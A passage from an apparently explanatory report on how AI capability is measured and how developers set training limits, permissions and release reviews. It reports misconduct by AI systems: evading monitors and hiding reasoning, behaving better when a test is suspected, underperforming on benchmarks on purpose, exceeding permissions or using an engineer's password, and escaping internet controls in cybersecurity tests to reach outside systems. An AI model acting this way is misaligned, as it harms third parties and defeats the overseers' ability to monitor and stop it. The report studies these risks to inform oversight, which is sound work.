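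On that estimate, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether results from open models apply to the leading closed ones.

#### Loss is easy to manipulate

To stay within this limit, a developer has to make its loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks it could do this without weakening the finished model. Engineers could change how quickly they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Some of these might be reasonable engineering choices anyway, which would make it hard to prove an intent to cheat.

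A small change in a model's predictions can move its loss outside Pachocki's window. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, which is inside the window. If it gave one token in every hundred a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, its loss would rise by 0.01 × (6.91 − 0.69), or about 0.06, to 0.75. That is well outside the window, although the model might be just as useful for almost every task. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

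Kaplan thinks a capability index would be harder to manipulate than pretraining loss, because customers care about what a model can do, not its loss. To manipulate the index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors would have a good chance of catching the lie. Heim and Koessler were more worried about developers deliberately underperforming on benchmarks. An index is safer than loss if auditors can test the product that customers and staff use, but a developer can cheat on either measure by submitting a weakened version.

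#### A limit could push developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to apply far more reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper pretrained model. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not count it. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

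Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that the grader should have penalised. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with tasks and a way to score them. A mistake in one environment can teach the model to pursue high scores at the expense of what users want. Kaplan argues that a stronger pretrained model learns the intended behaviour more easily from alignment training, the part of later training that teaches a model to be honest and avoid harm.

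Kaplan's evidence is a comparison of four Claude models that went through the same later training. 机器之心 gives their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger pretrained models scored better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test, so it may simply have behaved better when it suspected one. The comparison also can't show what happens when a developer gives a small model much more reinforcement learning, the case that worries him, because all four models had the same later training.

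Some evidence also supports Pachocki's side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Whether a limit on pretraining makes AI development safer therefore depends on whether the danger from flawed rewards grows faster than the danger from hidden reasoning. Neither company has measured how the two compare.

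#### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of the finished model. According to 机器之心, these include a capability index and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up their own research and how much of that research people still direct. Independent evaluators based at each company would test unreleased models. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it for research on more capable AI, to give the evaluators time to examine it.

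These additions address the first objection well, because a capability index would have separated GPT-4o from o1. They also make agreement harder. Two companies that accept a single number only have to negotiate its value, but with a combined system they also need a rule for models that look safe by loss and unsafe by the index.

### Comparing laboratories

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's caution that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's scale, and Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's, but this doesn't mean Fable is three times better.

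Part of the difficulty comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage (about 1,000 characters of English text or code) equally well, each with a total loss of 500 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Tokeniser | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tokens | 250 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
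| Shorter tokens | 333 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the limit were 1.8 per token, the second model would break it and the first would not, even though they predict the passage equally well. A company could also escape a per-token limit by switching to longer tokens. With 200 tokens, the same 500 nats would come to 2.5 per token. Loss per byte removes this loophole, because the number of bytes in the passage doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

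Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a loss limit that ignored this would make them look closer to any fixed threshold. If a rival's tokeniser produced a third more tokens, OpenAI's 0.70 would correspond to about 0.53 for that rival. OpenAI staff quickly replied that adjusting for this is easy, and the arithmetic is simple. OpenAI also changed its own tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may still distort the company's record. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for the change.

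Choosing the test text is harder, because a company that trains heavily on code will probably have a low loss on code, whatever its models can do elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about OpenAI's figures, since recent models have had more training on code. Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, using only text written after the models' training data ended. Reassuringly, the three measures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. Individual datasets agreed less well, so a shared test should draw on several.

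Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a test fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. A low loss would count against the company under a limit, but would help if the company wanted to advertise its progress.

### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They assess a simple version of the proposal, in which no company trains a model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good but other ways of slowing AI would be better.

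Their most important addition is that algorithmic progress can build up under a limit on loss, because the limit stops a company from training a better model but not from discovering how to train one. Suppose OpenAI stopped at a loss of 0.73 for six months while its researchers kept finding improvements that would lower its loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit ended, the company could reach about 0.65 in a single training run. It would skip the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new capabilities, and researchers would have no model in that range to study. Spies or departing employees might also pass the unused methods to a company that had never accepted the limit.

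Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could probably build still more capable ones without breaking the limit. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, which would raise their loss. Auditors would need to read the training code and inspect the data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

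They still favour the proposal for several reasons. Delay is valuable in itself, and a later burst of stored-up progress would make it harmful only if the harm from the burst outweighed the benefit of the extra time. A company that lifted its limit gradually might never have such a burst. Observers would probably notice blatant manipulation, and the companies could then improve the rule. The limit leaves out later training, but that is a reason to add other limits, and getting companies to accept one real limit could make the next easier. Companies might instead treat the first limit as enough and refuse the rest, but the group thinks that is the less likely outcome.

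Their support depends on a reasonable third party enforcing the limit, and Pachocki does not name one. They would be much more enthusiastic if the proposal also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

How much weight to give Larsen and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether one already wants AI development to slow down. They do, so they are not very worried that loss gives little information about specific dangers or that its floor is unknown. Those problems affect when to apply a limit, and they want one now. Someone who wants to stop only at a dangerous level of capability needs loss to identify that level, which it can't yet do. In either case, ending the pause is a problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

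### From a development limit to a rule about autonomy

Pachocki's limit would determine which models a company may train, but not what those models may do afterwards. A company could respect the limit and still give a weak model unsupervised access to a hospital's records, or cross it and keep the resulting model in a sealed laboratory.

Loss would also be a poor basis for deciding how much authority to give the software company's coding agent. Every version of the agent built on the same pretrained model has the same pretraining loss, whether or not later training taught it to obey prohibitions, so a rule based on loss would have to give them all the same authority. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do with an API key, a password that lets software use an online service.

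To use pretraining loss at all in setting autonomy, the company would first need to test the finished agent, with its tools, on the kind of work it will do. It would also need evidence that the agent stays within its permissions, which O'Shei suggests gathering in isolated environments. Then it would have to choose a cut-off for each permission based on the harm a mistake could cause, and monitor the agent closely enough to withdraw the permission in time.

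The company could still use loss to decide when to repeat that work. If its supplier switched to an underlying model with much lower loss on the same text, the company could require the engineer's approval again and retest the agent, because the agent's record with the old model would no longer be a reliable guide. A new model with the same loss would also need testing, since o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o.

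## Benchmark scores and task length

A benchmark score comes from testing the finished system, unlike training compute or pretraining loss. It is the share of tasks on a fixed list that the system passes with whatever tools, time and money the testers allow. The coding company's 90% therefore applies to one version of its agent, set up in one way and tested on one list of programming tasks.

The company needs evidence that the test's tasks represent the real work before it lets the agent change live systems based on that score. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a measure for a given decision. The same programming test might therefore be good enough for choosing between two agents whose work an engineer will check, but not for deciding that the engineer can stop checking it.

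### Evidence that a score is valid

Coverage is the easiest evidence to examine because it only requires comparing the test's tasks with the real ones. METR designs its software tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a program. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most jobs are messier, since they involve other people and outcomes that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's own messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. A test made of self-contained repairs may cover most of what the coding agent does to web pages, but it does not cover deciding whether to restructure a customer database at a busy time.

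Some newer tests are much broader. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and cybersecurity, which they made with 14 specialised data firms. That is still only about 19 tasks per field on average.

A valid score should also agree with other measures of the same thing. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but find it weak at software engineering. Epoch AI's staff, who graded work by hand, place GPT-6.2 Astra well behind Claude Fable 5.2. A company that had seen only one of these results would be too confident about which model to trust. Agreement can also mislead, because two tests made of tidy, automatically graded puzzles will tend to give similar results while leaving out the same parts of the job.

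The most important evidence for using a score to grant authority is that the score predicts results in use, and this evidence is also the hardest to find. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to measuring such results. Human evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Many of the projects involve architecture, video or graphic design, so the success rate is a poor guide to a coding agent's performance. But a developer who believes a benchmark predicts useful work could check whether models that score higher on it also get more of the index's projects accepted.

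Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences for *Measuring what Matters* (2025). About half lacked a clear definition of the abstract quality they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without those, the coding company can't tell whether a version that scores 92% is better than one that scores 88%, because on a test of 100 tasks, chance alone often produces a gap that large.

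Epoch AI also reviews individual benchmarks. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Epoch had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). This is a small sample, and Epoch chose which benchmarks to review. Still, a company that wanted to base an AI system's permissions on one of these eight would have found only one rated "Verified".

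### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs provides the clearest recent comparison between an index of benchmark scores and useful work. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded the results to the same standard as colleagues' work, and a score of 100% would have meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

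The leading models averaged 65%, which Hong and colleagues explain was still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't necessarily mean the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one.

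The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied on Epoch's index. Hong found that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when their work was graded by hand, and that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

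A cut-off on the index would give both models the same authority despite that gap. Even Fable's 82% is far below what unsupervised work requires. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time. To succeed on half of such tasks, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can meet most requirements and still complete almost no tasks.

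Because the models favour their own output, the coding company would take a risk if it replaced its engineer with a second copy of the agent. The copy might also favour the agent's work and approve changes that the engineer would have rejected.

The test is limited because Epoch used few tasks and research analysis is an unusual job. However, METR found a similar weakness in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

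Epoch also provides one good example of how to grant authority. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Epoch based this decision on the model's performance on the task itself, so it did not have to infer the model's ability from a general score.

### How an index places models on one scale

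No model takes every benchmark, and benchmarks differ in difficulty, so averaging the raw scores would be unfair to models that took the hard ones. Epoch's index handles this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Its basic equation is:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its scores separate models of similar capability. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) turns any difference into a score between 0 and 100%. If *α* is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best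 reproduce the known scores, which come from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks.

The unit size and zero point of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7, and it scored 150 after Epoch changed the scale.

Scores on the index are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so a rule with a cut-off of 146 would separate two models that the data barely distinguish. The score of an unchanged model can also change. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, whereas Mantell and Stewart put it at 166. A company with a cut-off of 165 would have refused the model on Lee's figure and accepted it on Mantell and Stewart's.

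### Time horizons

METR measures AI capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes.

METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

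ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

The left-hand side is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). Both *a* and *b* come from the agent's results. A larger *a* means a more capable agent, and a larger *b* means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, measured by how long they take people. Mistaking it for the time an agent can work alone matters for autonomy rules. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so they are likely to be longer than an experienced employee would need.

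Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 that runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks METR did have. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

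In November it updated the test with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The human task times are a further source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and noted that 29% of the task times are expert estimates because METR had no usable measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that such errors never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the attempts that people failed would raise horizons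 by 28–47%. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, but a cut-off for one agent depends on that agent's horizon.

### A scale without equal steps

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the index and the time horizon can show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much. Nobody has a scale that measures capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for heat.

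The argument relies on two links, one between a test score and the skill the test measures, and another between that skill and what people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking, since someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4. Comparing the sizes of gaps requires almost exact links, and these scores don't mean that the first person is 50% better at maths.

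Item response theory does not solve this, because the spacing between models on the index depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed, and other curves that fit the scores about as well would space the models differently. The index began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These newer benchmarks had about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones, and Lewis thinks they might explain some of the acceleration.

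Time horizons pose a different problem, which is how to convert minutes into capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests taking the logarithm, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. But doublings may not be equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

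Epoch AI regards its index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. Lewis seems right to reply that this is true only because of the assumptions built into the index.

This argument undermines a series of permissions granted at equal intervals, but not a single cut-off, which needs only the order of the models. Suppose the coding company gives its agent a new permission for every four hours of time horizon. If horizons double every four months, an agent will take four months to get from 4 hours to 8, but only about seven weeks to get from 12 to 16. If the company instead granted a permission for every five points on Epoch's index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year, each one would take a little over four months. The two schemes would give the same agents authority at very different speeds, and neither spacing is based on how dangerous the next permission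 is.

The company can measure losses in money, which does have equal steps. A $20,000 loss is twice a $10,000 loss. It can therefore set the cut-off for each permission by working out what a mistake with that permission would cost and how reliable the agent must be to make the risk acceptable, even if the resulting cut-offs are unevenly spaced, such as 71, 88 and 99.5.

### Why 50% is the wrong level

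An agent that succeeds half the time is useful when somebody checks its work. If a task takes an engineer 12 hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 30 minutes, the company saves a lot of time even though it throws half the attempts away. Without the check, the failed attempts reach customers too.

To estimate what the agent could do unchecked, suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate, λ, for each hour of human work in a task. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed this model, in which an agent's success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The probability of finishing a task of length *t* without a failure is *e*^(−λ*t*). Setting this to one half gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 / λ. The horizon for any other success rate, *p*, is then

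horizon at *p* = 50% horizon × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

For 99%, ln(1/0.99) is 0.01005 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate required | Longest task for an agent with a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

Because Opus 4.6's horizon is uncertain, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time could be anywhere from 5 to 57 minutes. If the coding company gave such an agent 200 ten-minute changes a day, about two would fail, compared with about 22 if they were two-hour changes.

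#### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's results suggest that much of an agent's failure comes from particular tasks it can't do, rather than from bad luck that builds up with length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task at the horizon had an even chance of success on every run, only one in 64 would show six successes in six runs, and another one in 64 would show six failures.

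Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. For an agent with a 30-minute horizon, the formula predicts 95% success on two-minute tasks and 50% on 30-minute ones, but their analysis implies that the two success rates are much closer together.

A constant rate would also make the 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor. In Lewis's figures, the 50% horizon grew about 2.5-fold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold, although these estimates are noisy.

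The real 99% horizon may well be shorter than one sixty-ninth. If 2% of tasks at every length contain something that the agent always gets wrong, it will never reach 99%, however short the task. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The formula is best used as a warning about the size of the gap. Before granting a permission, the company would have to count the agent's failures on the company's own short tasks. If the failures are confined to particular tasks, the company can then find the kinds of work that the agent always gets right and give it only those.

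### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. A similar gap appears in a newer benchmark of knowledge work that grades how completely a model finishes each task. A model can earn partial credit on nearly every task and still leave nearly all of them for a person to finish. The Decoder reports that the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks, and that no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

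The kind of error also changed as models improved. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable output, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details they could find only by combining several sources. These oversights are rarer, but each does more harm because people take longer to notice it. For example, if the coding agent makes a change that crashes immediately, that is much less dangerous than a change that bills some customers twice without anyone noticing.

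In a review of possible measures, METR describes counting the "nines" of reliability, defined as −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. At 200 changes a day, one nine means 20 failures a day, two nines means two a day, and three nines means one every five days. The improvement from two nines to three is only 0.9 percentage points, but it may be the one that matters to a company deciding whether to stop checking the changes.

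### Leaked tests, ceilings and budgets

A score can also overstate capability itself if the benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, because the model may remember solutions instead of working them out. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported faults in well-known open-source software. The researchers gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on software in the benchmark and 53% on software outside it. Some of that gap may come from file names that are easier to guess, so it does not show how much leaks raise a model's score. But it is a good reason for the coding company to write its own test from recent faults in its private code.

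Benchmarks also stop being informative when models score near the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on the interactive reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Later models can't score noticeably higher, so these tests can't rank them. Scores bunched near the maximum also correlate less with other measures. A model with a perfect score on 200 tasks could still have a failure rate of about 1.5%.

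When agents score too high on a benchmark to be measured, testers can lower the scores by limiting the agents' resources. METR cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that limited agents to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the agents succeeded too often for anyone to calculate their time horizons, so whether a horizon could be measured depended on the budget the testers chose.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. METR also cites AlphaCode, an older programming system that solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Such gains require a way to recognise a correct answer. Programming benchmarks provide one, but the coding agent has no set of known correct answers to check against when it works on a live payment system.

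Benchmark scores also depend on the tools a model uses. OpenAI obtained the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Using the adapter is fair if the product customers use also has it, but part of the apparent improvement may come from the adapter rather than the model.

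A permission based on a score should therefore apply to the whole set-up that was tested. If the coding company tests its agent with ten attempts per task but allows it only one on the live systems to save money, the 90% score does not measure the set-up in use.

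## Evidence about conduct in release decisions

The coding company could test its agent in exactly the set-up it plans to use and still learn little about whether the agent will stay within its limits, because a benchmark's grader usually checks only the finished work. An agent that repairs a fault using its own permissions therefore gets the same mark as one that uses an engineer's password.

The score can even favour an agent that exceeds its permissions. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 15 can be completed only by exceeding them. Of two perfectly skilled agents, one that stops and asks for help with those 15 tasks would score 85%, while one that ignores its limits would score 100%. Under the company's 90% rule, only the agent that ignores its limits would get access to live systems. Few benchmarks contain that many such tasks, but even a handful would reward agents for ignoring their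 limits.

Training compute and pretraining loss reveal even less about conduct, because neither reflects what later training rewarded.

Greater skill can also make the same conduct more dangerous, which a rule that widens authority as skill rises does not account for. Suppose permissions block 10 of the agent's 200 changes a day, and the agent tries to get round one block in twenty, or one every two days. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the company has a breach about every 20 days. A more skilled version might try just as often but succeed eight times in ten, causing a breach every two and a half days. To keep breaches at the old rate, it would have to try only an eighth as often.

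According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures, models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Capability levels at three developers

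Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In these frameworks, reaching a capability level is a warning sign that leads to more restrictions on the model.

Anthropic defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and at CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. These safeguards limit deployment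 scope more than autonomy, since Fable can still work alone for hours on an ordinary programming task.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies Critical, the company's top cybersecurity level, to a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

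Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes starting with early-warning tests, then analysing the model's capabilities more fully and deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

All three companies define their levels in words, so someone has to judge whether a model fits the description, though test scores can inform that decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Anthropic for this. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no result scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what score would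 have changed it.

He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. But after its own test of the model, METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. A tool can nearly double researchers' speed without being able to replace them, so whether the model crossed the threshold depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic had updated in August.

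Reviewers inside a company have a stake in the outcome, so the company could publish in advance which results would lead it to raise a model's autonomy level. That would limit the reviewers' discretion without basing the decision on a score alone.

#### Who decides

The company usually makes the final decision itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve a risk report only when the decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk Anthropic would add to what other developers already create. An independent reviewer must examine the report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text from the published version.

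At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can review release decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee can halt a release, but seems unsure how much this power means in practice. At Google, an internal body must approve a documented safety argument before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

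Conduct also affects release decisions. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one series of tests, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran to measure hacking skill. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

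### Safety cases

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

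Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Splitting the argument into claims can greatly reduce the evidence a company needs. Suppose the coding company wants to show that its agent will delete customer records without permission less than once in 100,000 changes. Testing that directly would take about 300,000 clean trials. The company could instead claim that the agent attempts such a deletion less than once in 1,000 changes and that the database blocks at least 99% of attempts. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one in 100,000. Supporting the first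 claim with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean trials of the agent, and supporting the second would take about 300 of the database.

That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A skilled agent might attempt a deletion mainly when it has found a gap in the database's protections. The block would then fail far more often than it did when tested separately. A safety case must therefore give reasons to think its protections fail independently, and those reasons become harder to find as agents become more skilled.

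### Reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into stages. To move to the next stage, a model must pass a review that also covers its safeguards. The main evidence about conduct comes from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
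|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, staff messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Work for customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolating the model at that stage. Letting staff use the model removes much of that isolation, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model bypasses security restrictions and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour. It also replays records of staff programming work to see how the new model would act.

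Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the monitoring warnings from when staff used the model. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

A review would achieve little if OpenAI could not intervene afterwards. On 20 September 2026, a research agent reached an outside chatbot from a system that should have been offline. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though someone still has to decide to give that instruction.

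### GPT-6.1 Astra

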